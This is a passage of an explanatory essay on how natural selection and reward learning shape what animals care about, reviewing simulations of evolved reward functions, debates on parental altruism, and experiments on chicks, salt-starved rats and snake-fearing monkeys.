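The commenter's example was an environment in which any mistake kills. Suppose an animal has to make 20 choices in a row, each between a safe option and a fatal one, and nothing it senses tells them apart. A naive learner picks at random, so its chance of surviving all 20 is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

Reward learning cannot improve these odds, because an animal that tries a fatal option does not live to learn from it.

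In a population of 1,048,576 naive learners, the expected number of survivors is one, and the chance of at least one survivor is about 63 percent. With five million learners, that chance rises above 99 percent. Whether the next generation benefits depends on why the survivor chose as it did. If it was lucky 20 times, its offspring face the same odds. If 20 genes each fixed one of the choices, offspring that inherit all 20 will survive. Even if each gene had a 1 percent chance of mutating, about 82 percent of the offspring would inherit the full set.

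Selection therefore succeeds where learning from scratch fails. But the survivor may have passed on only 20 reflexes, such as turning left at the first fork and right at the second. An animal can follow reflexes without preferring one future to another, so this inheritance need not include any concern for the world. The example is also a weak test of reward learning, since a world where every mistake is fatal is about as unfavourable to it as possible. In most real environments a short fall hurts before a long one kills, and many poisons taste bitter. An animal born with a dislike of pain and bitterness can learn from these warnings. It inherited the dislike, but Byrnes agrees that animals inherit their reward functions.

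When organisms can survive their mistakes, learning can help evolution find an answer that would otherwise be very hard to reach. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed this in 1987 by simulating organisms with 20 switches, where only one combination of settings was useful. A gene could fix its switch correctly, fix it incorrectly or leave it open, and each organism could guess at its open switches up to 1,000 times during its life. At the start, half the genes were open and a quarter were wrong, so only about 3 organisms in 1,000 had no wrong genes and could succeed. Those that found the answer sooner had more offspring, and a population of just 1,000 evolved towards it.

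*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) points out that the experimenters, rather than the organisms, determined when learning had found the answer and should stop. A real animal has to judge for itself whether things are going well. It could learn how to do this, but something would then have to guide that learning too. Batali and Grundy conclude that at least one of an animal's systems for evaluating its actions must be innate, since otherwise there would be an infinite regress.

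### Creatures that inherit their likes

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated creatures that had such a system and no guidance except natural selection. The creatures lived on a grid with plants, predators, trees and walls. They died if they starved or suffered too much damage, and reproduced if they gathered enough energy. No programmer rewarded them for eating or avoiding predators.

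Each creature inherited two small neural networks. An evaluation network took in what the creature sensed, including its own health and energy, and produced a number for how good the situation was. This network stayed the same for life. An action network chose the creature's moves. The genes set its starting weights, and learning then changed them, using the change in the evaluation from one moment to the next as the reward:

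r = E(s′) − E(s)

Here E(s) scores the old situation and E(s′) the new one. A creature whose genes gave a high score to being near plants would receive a positive reward when it stepped towards one, and would become more likely to do so again. A creature whose genes gave plants a low score would train itself to avoid food. It would probably starve, and its genes would become rarer.

Ackley and Littman compared this design with creatures that only evolved, only learned, had fixed random networks or moved at random. Populations that combined learning with evolution most often survived to the end of the simulation. Learning alone came fairly close, while evolution alone did much worse. Ackley and Littman suggested that a good evaluation is easier to specify than good behaviour. A single connection can make plants attractive, and the creature can then learn to move towards them. A creature that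 relies on inborn behaviour needs a separate response for a plant to the north, south, east or west.

They also ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. There they saw what they called shielding, where good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation from selection. A creature that flees predators by instinct may live long enough to breed even if its evaluation network gives predators a high score. Selection acts on what an animal does, so it can leave the animal with wrong likes if something else keeps them from affecting its behaviour.

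One weakness of this simulation is that the creatures could sense their own health and energy, the two quantities that decided whether they lived and reproduced. Batali and Grundy removed this help. Their simplest worlds had sixteen states and four actions, and nothing marked which features of a state affected fitness. In some of these worlds, the agents still evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning. These evaluations were also systematically distorted, often in ways that improved the agents' behaviour by exploiting regularities in the world or making important features easier to learn.

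Combining learning with evolution does not always give an advantage. Batali and Grundy found one in only some of their simulations. Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, reports that researchers still disagree about the advantage after more than three decades. In his own experiments, it depended on conditions such as noise during learning and selection.

### The best reward for a limited learner

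If selection shapes the reward function, it might seem that the ideal one would simply reward fitness, the measure of an animal's reproductive success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this idea by treating the choice of a reward function as a search problem. Take a learner A, a set R of possible reward functions and a range of environments. Put the learner in a randomly chosen environment e with reward function r, and let it live out its life. This produces a history h, and a fitness function F gives the history a score. The optimal reward function is

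r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h(A, r, e))]

where E[…] is the average over environments, and argmax picks out the r with the highest average. The learner never receives the fitness score. It learns only from r, while the search compares whole lives by F.

In one experiment, each agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided by walls, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between agents but stayed the same throughout an agent's life. Eating relieved hunger for one step, and every step without hunger added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, all of which depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The best one gave these rewards:

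| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A reward that copied fitness, with a positive number for being fed and zero for everything else, did very poorly. The researchers then allowed any two numbers, one for being fed and one for being hungry. Many other reward functions still did better than the best of these, and all of those gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. The best penalty for thirst was small, 0.04, which is the difference between the first two rewards in the table. With a much larger penalty, agents put so much effort into avoiding thirst that they didn't eat enough.

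The agent needs a separate penalty for thirst because it learns slowly. Singh and colleagues used Q-learning, a relative of temporal difference learning that estimates the value of each action in each situation. With unlimited experience, an agent rewarded only for eating would learn that it has to drink first. But the reward for drinking comes only after the agent has walked across the grid and eaten, and value spreads backwards from the meal one step at a time. A small penalty for thirst gives the agent a reason to drink long before it has learned the connection between drinking and eating.

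Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can make up for an agent's limits. So even a designer who cares only about one goal may do best to give the agent a different one. But finding a good reward also takes computation. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues address this problem with an agent that searches for a better reward function as it learns how to behave. They found that it could be worth devoting some of the agent's limited computation to that search instead of using it all to pursue the original goal.

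Another reason animals don't learn from fitness directly is that no signal of it could arrive in time. An animal's reproductive success depends on what happens to its descendants, much of it after the animal has died. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that rewarding the wrong substitute for fitness can undermine reproduction. They simulated a population of agents that had no set task except to survive in their environment. Agents rewarded for energy lost interest in mating, and the researchers had to add a separate reward for it.

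A good reward function can encourage behaviour before it has any benefit. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of each agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions encouraged agents to open boxes from the start. These agents spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes and could exploit the food as soon as it arrived, while agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn then that opening boxes led to food. An observer who saw only the first half might have concluded that the agents liked opening boxes for its own sake.

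*Where Do Rewards Come From?* tested every candidate in its set, which is practical only for a small set, and later searches have been less exhaustive. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for reward functions and found several that improved learning compared with the task's own reward. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, uses no designer's measure of success. His simulated creatures inherit from their mothers a set of numbers that determine how rewarding various things are. They adjust these numbers from their own experience and pass the adjusted versions to their young. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful in the long run, and responded appropriately to new objects. Genes do not pass on experience in this way, so Bailey's result is not a model of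 ordinary biological evolution.

### A concern or a dependable feeling

In the food and water experiment, reward depended on thirst and hunger, which are states of the agent. If selection gives animals rewards like these, it may have given parents a pleasant feeling when their children are well, rather than a concern for the children. A parent who wants the feeling and a parent who wants the child to be well will both feed a hungry child. Selection can favour one over the other only if they sometimes behave differently or if one motive takes more resources to develop and maintain.

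The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that selection would probably have favoured real concern for offspring. They compared three designs for a parent. A hedonist ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, and helps the child as a means to these. An altruist wants the child to do well as an end in itself. A pluralist wants both. Sober and Wilson judged the designs by whether ancestral animals could have had them (availability), how dependably each leads to care when the child needs it (reliability) and how much energy each uses (energetic efficiency).

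They illustrated reliability with a bacterium that oxygen harms. It could detect oxygen directly, or it could use depth as a guide, since deeper water usually contains less. The indirect method fails wherever deeper water doesn't contain less oxygen, so the direct method is more reliable, other things being equal. The hedonist resembles the bacterium that relies on depth. It helps the child only if the child's need causes it distress and helping is the way to relieve that distress.

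Some invented numbers make the argument more exact. Suppose the hedonist, the altruist and the pluralist each notice a child's need 90 percent of the time. If noticing it distresses the hedonist in 90 percent of those cases, the hedonist helps 81 percent of the time. An altruist whose concern always leads to action helps 90 percent of the time, but if that concern fails in 10 percent of cases, the altruist helps no more often than the hedonist. The pluralist has both motives and helps unless both fail. If the failures are independent, the pluralist helps 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent, of the time. Unless the two motives always fail together, having both is therefore an advantage even if neither is more reliable than the other.

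Sober and Wilson thought the other two criteria did not count against the pluralist. The hedonist already has to form beliefs about whether the child is well, so an animal that can do this could probably also have formed a desire for the child to be well. They also saw no reason why one more desire should take much more energy.

They also argued that learning could weaken a hedonistic parent's desire to help. If the parent looks after a child and doesn't feel any better, experience should make the parent less inclined to do it again, as an agent would lose interest in a button that had stopped producing reward. The desire to help would last only if something prevented the parent from learning that helping doesn't always feel good.

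Sober and Wilson treat the hedonist's belief that helping brings pleasure as an ordinary belief, which evidence can overturn. The philosopher Stephen Stich's 2007 paper *Evolution, Altruism and Cognitive Architecture* argues that this belief might resist evidence. Cognitive scientists have described belief-like states that are largely cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning, and selection could have built the link between helping and pleasure into one of these states. A parent with this fixed link would be an egoist who dependably helps, and the argument from learning would not rule such a parent out.

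Stich recognised that this raises a problem about what counts as egoism. Suppose a parent knows that a drug would make neglecting the child feel exactly as good as helping, but helps anyway because of the fixed link. On reflection, the parent believes that both futures will feel the same, while a separate mechanism still treats helping as more pleasant. If the test is how an agent chooses between futures it expects to feel the same, this parent behaves like someone who cares about the child. A defender of egoism can still say that a false forecast of pleasure explains the choice, but a false forecast that no evidence can correct would be very hard to tell apart from concern for the child.

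Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson in a 2011 reassessment, arguing that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to support all of his conclusions. Schulz later put more weight on the mental effort of egoism. An egoist has to work out whether helping serves its own interests, which takes time and attention that a direct motive would save. He allowed that an animal could save the same effort by helping reflexively, without caring about the outcome, so his argument counts against pure egoism more than it supports altruism.

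Selection also does not always favour the parent who cares most. The essay *Recreating the caring drive* notes that selection removes animals that spend too much on their young as well as those that spend too little, and that parents with few resources may let some offspring die. The best design makes parents help when helping increases fitness, so a second motive that leads them to help at the wrong times may reduce fitness.

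### Simple drives and the love of a child

Sober and Wilson's comparison assumes that selection supplies the parent's final motive. In a planner of the kind Byrnes describes, selection could instead supply feelings from which the parent learns that motive. A parent born finding a baby's cries unpleasant and its smiles pleasant could learn to want the baby safe, as a child learns to want candy, and could then protect the baby without calculating how doing so would feel.

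*Recreating the caring drive* argues that evolution repeatedly produced mothers who love their babies because love is a simpler solution than a long list of fixed procedures. A mother has to recognise her baby, keep track of it, predict what it will do and guess what it needs. If she loves her baby, she will use her general intelligence for all of this. The essay adds that if parental care relied on a few simple rules, it should fail badly in modern surroundings, yet parents still look after their children and stray animals raise their young in cities.

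One reader replied that human instincts for infant care are probably quite simple: crying is mildly unpleasant, breastfeeding relieves discomfort, happy babies are pleasant to look at, and one's own baby smells good. The reader thought that people learn much of the rest from their culture, and that they have a general capacity for empathy that may or may not attach to their children. The reader saw no reason why such simple drives should fail in the modern world. The essay's author answered that parents often accept a child's tears now so that the child will be happier later, which dislike of crying alone would not explain. Learning could still explain it, if a parent who began by disliking the cries came to value the child's welfare.

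Neither side in this discussion offered evidence showing how much of a parent's love is present before any experience of the child. The discussion also doesn't settle how genes could pick out a baby, or anything else in the world, before the animal has learned what that thing is.

### Was there selection for caring about the world?

In a thread under *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher's page of brief posts, Turner argued that people learn by reward and care about many real things, which is evidence that reward learning tends to produce such concern. His opponent called this evidence incredibly weak, because animals come from millions of generations of selection for the effective pursuit of external goals. We should therefore expect them to have such goals whatever reward learning does by itself, the opponent argued, since evolution could have used an unusual form of reward learning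 or added other mechanisms. Turner also questioned whether selection strongly favored people who care about the world.

The opponent put this in terms of Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that reward-trained agents mostly care about things other than reward, and H₂ that they usually care about reward. The fact that people care about the world multiplies the odds of H₁ against H₂ by

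P(people care about the world | H₁) / P(people care about the world | H₂)

The numerator of this fraction is at most 1, and the denominator is high if evolution would probably have made people care about the world anyway. The opponent suggested 80 percent as an example, which gives a factor of at most 1.25 and would move someone from even odds to at most 56 percent confidence in H₁. Turner put the denominator at about 20 percent, which allows a factor of up to 5 and would move the same person to at most 83 percent. Both used the same rule, and their conclusions differed almost entirely because they disagreed about how strongly selection favours caring about the world.

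To defend his lower figure, Turner imagined an ancestor who cared only about rewarding feelings. This man likes how it feels to eat bread, have sex and watch his son's birth, but he has no concern for his son apart from habits that keep the feelings coming. Doing the real things may be the best way to get those feelings. Turner asked how this man would have lower fitness than someone who truly cared.

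Turner considered some possible answers. The man might find shortcuts to pleasure, such as masturbation, and neglect to have children, but many people enjoy masturbation and selection has not removed it. Other people might notice that he was only using them, but a man who enjoys his friends' success has reason to help them, so they may have little cause to avoid him. Turner also thought that evolution can reach only some designs from where it starts. If reward learners normally care about reward, he saw no clear path by which selection would have moved people away from caring about it.

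Another participant asked whether this man would die for his children where that would increase his fitness. Each child carries half of a parent's genes, so a parent who dies to save three children saves more copies of those genes, on average, than he loses. Someone who wants only future feelings has little reason to make that sacrifice. Turner agreed that his theory predicts the man probably would not die for his children. He could think of ways around this, such as a learned drive to keep one's children safe or a learned association between sacrifice and status, but admitted that they felt contrived. He tentatively counted the case as one bit of evidence against his doubt, enough to double the odds that the doubt was wrong.

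Self-sacrifice is harder to explain in an agent that plans for future pleasure than in one that acts on its present values. A parent who has learned to value a child's safety may die to protect the child even though no reward can follow. This parent cares about the child, so selection for sacrifice would favour reward learners of the kind Byrnes and Turner expect over those that seek only feelings. It would not show that the concern had to be innate.

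### Learning inside evolution

The commenter's choice between evolution and reinforcement learning fits these cases poorly, because selection often works by shaping what an animal learns from. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, an agent with water in one corner learned to walk to that corner. No reward function in the experiment could have contained that preference, since the corner changed from one agent to the next and the reward depended only on hunger and thirst. If the water had been in a different corner, the same inherited reward would have produced a preference for that corner. Without the penalty for thirst, the agent might have learned much too slowly that it needed to go to the water at all. Singh and colleagues describe this as a division of labour in which the reward function captures what is constant across environments and the learned values capture what is particular to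 one.

The two processes also work at very different speeds. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second. At that rate, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the population's genes once. In a comment under his critique of Silver and Sutton, Byrnes therefore insists that learning within a human lifetime is a better example of reinforcement learning than evolution is.

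Learning can also influence what later generations inherit. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that animals able to learn a useful behaviour survive long enough for selection to favour descendants that are born with more of it. What a parent learns does not enter its genes, but offspring that need less practice have an advantage. An animal born afraid of snakes, for example, may owe its fear to ancestors that each had to learn it. Batali and Grundy found this effect in some of their simulated worlds, where behaviours that early generations had to learn became increasingly innate in later ones.

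## Chicks, rats and monkeys: concern that comes before experience

Watching an animal in the wild rarely shows whether it was born with a concern or learned it, because it starts learning as soon as it can sense anything. In a laboratory, researchers can control what an animal sees and tastes before they test it. Newly hatched chicks suit this work well. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* notes that they can walk on their first day and grow up without a caregiver, so an experimenter can control everything they see.

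### The first moving thing

Soon after hatching, a chick becomes attached to a conspicuous object that it has seen moving. It follows the object and tries to rejoin it when they are separated. Biologists call this filial imprinting. The object is usually the mother hen, but chicks in laboratories have imprinted on boxes, balls and shapes on a screen. Seeing the object for long enough is sufficient, even if it never feeds or warms them.

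Chicks are predisposed to attach to some things over others. In the 1980s, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn gave chicks reared in the dark a choice between a stuffed junglefowl, the wild relative of the domestic hen, and other objects. The chicks preferred the fowl to a jumbled version of it, unless the jumbled version still had a recognisable head and neck. But they did not prefer the fowl to a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator. The review *Thinking chickens* reports that chicks would also rather approach points of light that move like a walking hen than the same lights moving at random. To rule out learning, researchers for *The Evolution of Social Orienting* hatched 40 chicks in darkness and made sure that none saw a face before the test, whether an experimenter's or another chick's.

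The inborn bias and the learned attachment seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Horn and Brian McCabe damaged a small region of the forebrain in some chicks. This badly weakened the chicks' preference for a box they had been exposed to, but had much less effect on their preference for a stuffed fowl.

A chick's makeup therefore includes a crude attraction to things with a head and neck and a rule for becoming attached to whatever it sees most, which depends on its surroundings. A chick that follows a red box did not inherit a concern for red boxes, but it formed one without food or any other separate reward. However, the sight of a suitable object can itself act as a reward. In 1969, Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese found that day-old chicks would learn to press a pedal that switched on a flashing light. The commenter could count the attachment rule as makeup, but it determines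 only how the concern forms, not its object.

### Looking behind the screen

A chick that wants to be near an object will look for it behind a screen only if it expects the object to still be there. Psychologists call this expectation object permanence. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) tested whether chicks need to learn this expectation by watching things disappear and come back.

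In the first experiment, eight chicks hatched in darkness, and researchers wearing night-vision goggles carried them to separate chambers with displays on two opposite walls. For four days, each chick saw a single red, three-lobed object moving around a virtual room that contained nothing it could move behind. The chicks were fed loose grain because a heap of grain, unlike an object, does not keep its shape.

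The chicks then started each test trial by walking up to the object. Two virtual screens rose from the floor. In some trials the object moved behind one of them. In others, a screen slid to the middle, covered the object and carried it back to the side. The object then stayed hidden for two minutes. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent significantly more time near the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven did so when the screen had moved. A chick that only went to where the object vanished would have failed the moving-screen trials, because the object vanished in the middle of the room.

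The second experiment gave some chicks evidence against object permanence. Four chicks grew up seeing the object always reappear from behind the screen it had gone behind. Another four always saw it reappear from behind the opposite screen, as if it had jumped across unseen. Both patterns were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of examples. In the test, the screens stayed up. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the screen the object had gone behind.

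If chicks find it rewarding to be close to the object, the chicks in the unnatural world had thousands of chances to learn to wait by the other screen, but they didn't learn it. The groups were very small, but the chicks completed well over a thousand trials each on average, and every chick in the second experiment chose the same way. The second experiment allows a simpler explanation than the first does, because a chick could choose the natural screen just by going to the spot where the object vanished. The result may reflect a persistent habit of searching rather than a belief about objects.

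Wood and colleagues do not claim that experience is irrelevant. Chicks reared with objects that move jerkily in full view later do worse at finding hidden objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks of this age learned to recognise objects with surfaces but failed to recognise line drawings of the same objects.

The expectation may itself be learned inside the egg. Long before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina as compact patches that move along connected paths, much as objects do. Wood and colleagues suggest that these waves could train the visual system through a rule that strengthens connections between neurons according to when they fire. This training would involve no reward and no input from the outside world. They also speculate that later evidence has so little effect because this early period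 of learning closes.

Object permanence is an expectation, so it belongs to the chicks' model of the world rather than to their values. But an animal without it could hardly want anything for an object it cannot currently sense. The chicks had this precondition for concern without learning it from reward.

### A disgusting lever that became attractive

Rats provide a more direct test of wanting. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught 12 rats that a metal lever predicted something disgusting. Each time the lever came out of the wall, with a sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite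 wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had not yet tasted salt in the new state, and the intense saltiness had always been unpleasant before.

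After the injections, the rats' interest in the sugar lever did not increase and they continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections had not just made them keen to chew metal. When the researchers delivered the salt again later that day, the rats responded with the tongue movements they usually made to sugar. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, the salt lever lost most of its attraction, although they had not tasted the very salty solution again. Robinson and Berridge allow that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive.

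A value function learned only from past reward predicts that the rat will back away from the lever. If each salty pulse has a reward of −1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the lever's value falls to −0.5 after one pulse, −0.75 after two, and practically −1 after 50. It is still −1 on the morning of the test, since nothing has happened to change it. Showing the lever without salt gives a reward of 0, which moves the value to −0.5 and then −0.25, but never above zero. Even if each pulse now brought a reward of 1, the rat would need two of them before the lever had a positive value, whereas the real rats approached the lever without needing any.

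### Scoring what the lever predicts

A reward learner could behave like the rats if its reward depended on the state of its body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models salt appetite by giving an ordinary reinforcement learner a drive, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state. In a simple version, H is the amount of sodium in the body, H* is the ideal amount, and the drive is

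D(H) = (H* − H)²

The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H before) − D(H after)

Suppose the ideal is 10 and a pulse of salt water adds 4. For a rat already at 10, the drive rises from 0 to 16, and the reward is −16. For a rat at 4, the drive falls from 36 to 4, and the reward is 32. Under the same rule, the same salt can be a punishment or a reward, depending on the rat's current level.

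This is not yet enough to explain the first approach. An agent that remembers only that the lever was worth −16 will go on avoiding it. The agent also has to remember that the lever predicts salt, and then apply the reward rule to the expected salt using its present level of sodium. Robinson and Berridge describe the result with a formula in which a bodily state, κ (kappa), adjusts the remembered value at the moment the animal meets the cue:

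Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

In the state the rat learned in, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the lever keeps its old value. If r is −1 and the lack of sodium raises log κ to 3, the lever is immediately worth 2, leaving aside any later reward. To fit the experiment, κ has to rise for salt and stay the same for sugar, so the brain must have stored what each lever predicts as well as its value.

Something innate in the rats appears to have evaluated the expectation of salt before any salt arrived. This resembles Byrnes's second explanation of the rabbit case, in which the thought of an event produces reward or penalty by itself. The planner described earlier works differently, because its reward function corrects the agent's values only after the agent has acted.

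The effect does not extend to everything a rat does. In some earlier experiments, rats with a new salt appetite did not repeat actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted it again. Robinson and Berridge think a distinctive cue makes the difference. Cues can also mislead rats. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), salt-starved rats will drink a bitter or sour liquid that once contained salt but no longer does.

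The experiment shows that an animal can want something that has never felt good to it, which gives the inheritance view a clear example of a want directed by inherited makeup. It doesn't show that reward learning can't produce such wants, because the rats learned about the lever in the ordinary way and their makeup changed the value of what they had learned. The want also concerns the rat's own body more than the world around it. Selection could build it in fairly easily, since saltiness has its own receptors on the tongue.

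### Fear of snakes, but not of flowers

A response to snakes is harder to encode in genes, because no receptor responds to snakes alone. Susan Mineka and Michael Cook studied how rhesus monkeys come to fear them. Monkeys from the wild were usually afraid of snakes, but most of the laboratory-reared monkeys in their experiments were not at first. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes a 1984 experiment by Mineka and colleagues in which six unafraid monkeys watched their parents react to real and toy snakes. Five of the six quickly became afraid.

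Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, asked whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. Monkeys cannot be told to act afraid of flowers, so the researchers filmed two monkeys reacting fearfully to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the video to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or brightly coloured artificial flowers. The fearful behaviour was identical in both versions.

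Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one of the two versions over 12 sessions. Before and after, the researchers measured how long each monkey took to reach over a toy snake, flowers or a wooden block for food, and counted signs of disturbance such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. Neither group was afraid at the start. Afterwards, monkeys that had seen the snake version hesitated to reach over toy snakes and showed signs of disturbance, while those that had seen the flower version still reached over flowers as readily as over blocks.

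The monkeys could see and learn about the flowers. In an earlier experiment, they had learned about as quickly when flowers signalled a food reward as when toy snakes did. In a second experiment with 20 other monkeys, Cook and Mineka replaced the snake with a toy crocodile and the flowers with a toy rabbit. The monkeys came to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit, so the first result was not just due to animals being more frightening than plants.

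Each session contained 12 one-minute displays of fear, or 144 over the whole experiment. Suppose each display moved a monkey's fear of flowers 1 percent of the remaining distance to its maximum. After 144 displays, the fear would have reached 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 76 percent of the maximum. But probably fewer of the displays were effective. Mineka and Cook found that observers were distressed the first time they watched a frightened monkey, but only those that could see the snake stayed distressed in later sessions. If the flower group also got used to the displays after the first session, only 12 would have been effective, and the fear would have reached about 11 percent of the maximum, which a test could easily miss. The monkeys may therefore be able to learn a fear of flowers, but much more slowly than a fear of snakes.

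These findings suggest that a frightened companion is unpleasant to watch, and that the observer blames whatever the companion seems to be reacting to, provided it is the right sort of thing. The companion's fear works like a penalty, and the observer's innate makeup affects which object it blames. This is learning from others, as the inheritance view would predict, but it is not imitation learning in the technical sense, because the observer learns from its own distress. Watching others can also prevent fear. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (2026) cites another experiment by Mineka and Cook, in which monkeys that first watched a calm companion with a snake later acquired little or no fear from a frightened one.

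Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed that an evolved "fear module" centred on the amygdala responds preferentially and automatically to ancient dangers, and that deliberate thought has little control over it. Researchers disagree about how much experience this module needs. *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, a study of marmosets, cites several reports of captive-bred monkeys that feared snakes without having met one. But *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* describes infant bonnet macaques that let go of their mothers and walk fearlessly towards snakes until the mothers grab them, while older juveniles freeze or jump back. The age difference could come from learning or from a response that matures late. *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* (2019) warns against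 relying too much on simplified laboratory images and allows for both innate and acquired processes.

Fear of heights looks more clearly innate, and *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (2026) lists it as such. Chicks less than a day old avoid an apparent drop covered with glass. Human babies, however, seem to need experience of moving around to develop the full fear, whatever evolution contributes. When Joseph Campos and colleagues lowered babies over the glass, those that could not yet crawl showed a slower heartbeat, which suggests interest, while those of the same age that could crawl tended to show a faster one, which suggests fear. Babies who could not crawl but had spent many hours in a wheeled walker reacted like crawlers.

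### Concepts that form after the genes have done their work

Turner built a general argument on this observation in a 2022 essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Genes can specify a receptor for salt or a circuit that reacts to a looming shadow, because the input arrives along the same nerves in every animal. But each brain builds a concept such as "my family" or "my own death" from experience, and the neurons that end up representing it may differ from one person to the next. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to contain instructions for finding that concept in a brain that has not yet formed it. Turner thinks this is probably too difficult, and concludes that genes influence such values indirectly, through learning and fairly simple reward circuits.

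If Turner is right, evolution could not have given people a ready-made concern for human flourishing, since nobody is born with the concept. That would weaken the part of the inheritance view that relies on makeup. But the argument concerns what genes can easily do, and it doesn't show exactly where the limit lies. Object permanence is fairly abstract, yet chicks have it within days of hatching. Some learned abilities also develop in predictable locations. In most people, for instance, a region on the underside of the brain comes to respond strongly to faces, and genes might be able to act on the approximate location.

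Byrnes agrees that genes cannot refer directly to learned concepts, but proposes a way around the problem. According to Asterisk, he divides the brain into a steering system and a learning system. The steering system is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its rules are mostly fixed from birth. The learning system includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It builds a model of the world and makes plans, but produces little of use at birth. Circuits between the two, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering system is about to do.

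Snakes can illustrate how this would work:

1. The steering system has its own crude senses. One of them is the superior colliculus, a largely innate visual structure in the midbrain that reacts quickly to motion, faces and threats. It responds to something long that slithers, without any idea of what a snake is.
2. This sets off an innate reaction. The animal jumps back, its heart races, and the steering system issues a penalty.
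3. Meanwhile, the learning system has been forming concepts from everything the animal senses. Some of its neurons are active when a snake is present, and others respond to grass, sunlight or the time of day.
4. A Thought Assessor receives input from many of these neurons and tries to predict the alarm. It strengthens the connections that improve its prediction and weakens the rest. Grass often appears without any alarm, so the connection from "snake" survives and the one from "grass" fades.
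5. From then on, the thought of a snake can trigger the steering system, even if the animal has only heard a rustle or, in a person, read the word.

The assessor can use the same kind of error correction that divided credit between the button and the current. Suppose its weights for "snake" and "grass" both start at zero and its learning rate is 0.5. A snake in the grass, which causes alarm, alternates with grass alone, which does not. After three rounds, the weights are about 0.72 for "snake" and 0.14 for "grass". Genes supplied the alarm and a circuit that learns what predicts it, so they didn't have to specify where the snake concept would be.

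Byrnes applied the same idea to salt in a 2020 essay, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*. An assessor learns that the lever predicts a salty taste. The steering system combines that prediction with its own reading of the body's sodium and produces a reward if sodium is low, without needing any information about levers. This would explain why the rats wanted the lever at once.

The harder cases have no sensory detector. Asterisk gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. No fixed circuit can recognise a scientist, but an assessor trained on simpler social situations might generalise to this one. Laughter may extend to new situations in the same way. Byrnes thinks innate circuits trigger it when an animal detects slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling, and that the learning system gradually finds more abstract situations with the same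 combination.

In this account, what an animal comes to care about depends on its surroundings as well as its detectors. The chicks that preferred a fowl to a jumble of parts did not prefer it to a polecat. In nature, chicks imprint on a hen because they nearly always hatch near one, but a chick that hatches near a virtual red shape will seek out the shape instead. If human concern for others forms similarly, our innate makeup may make us likely to care about others without specifying which others.

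### How much of this neuroscience has shown

Some parts of Byrnes's account have good evidence behind them. Researchers have found that the activity of certain dopamine neurons largely matches reward prediction errors, and have traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. Asterisk also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there, but it could have other explanations.

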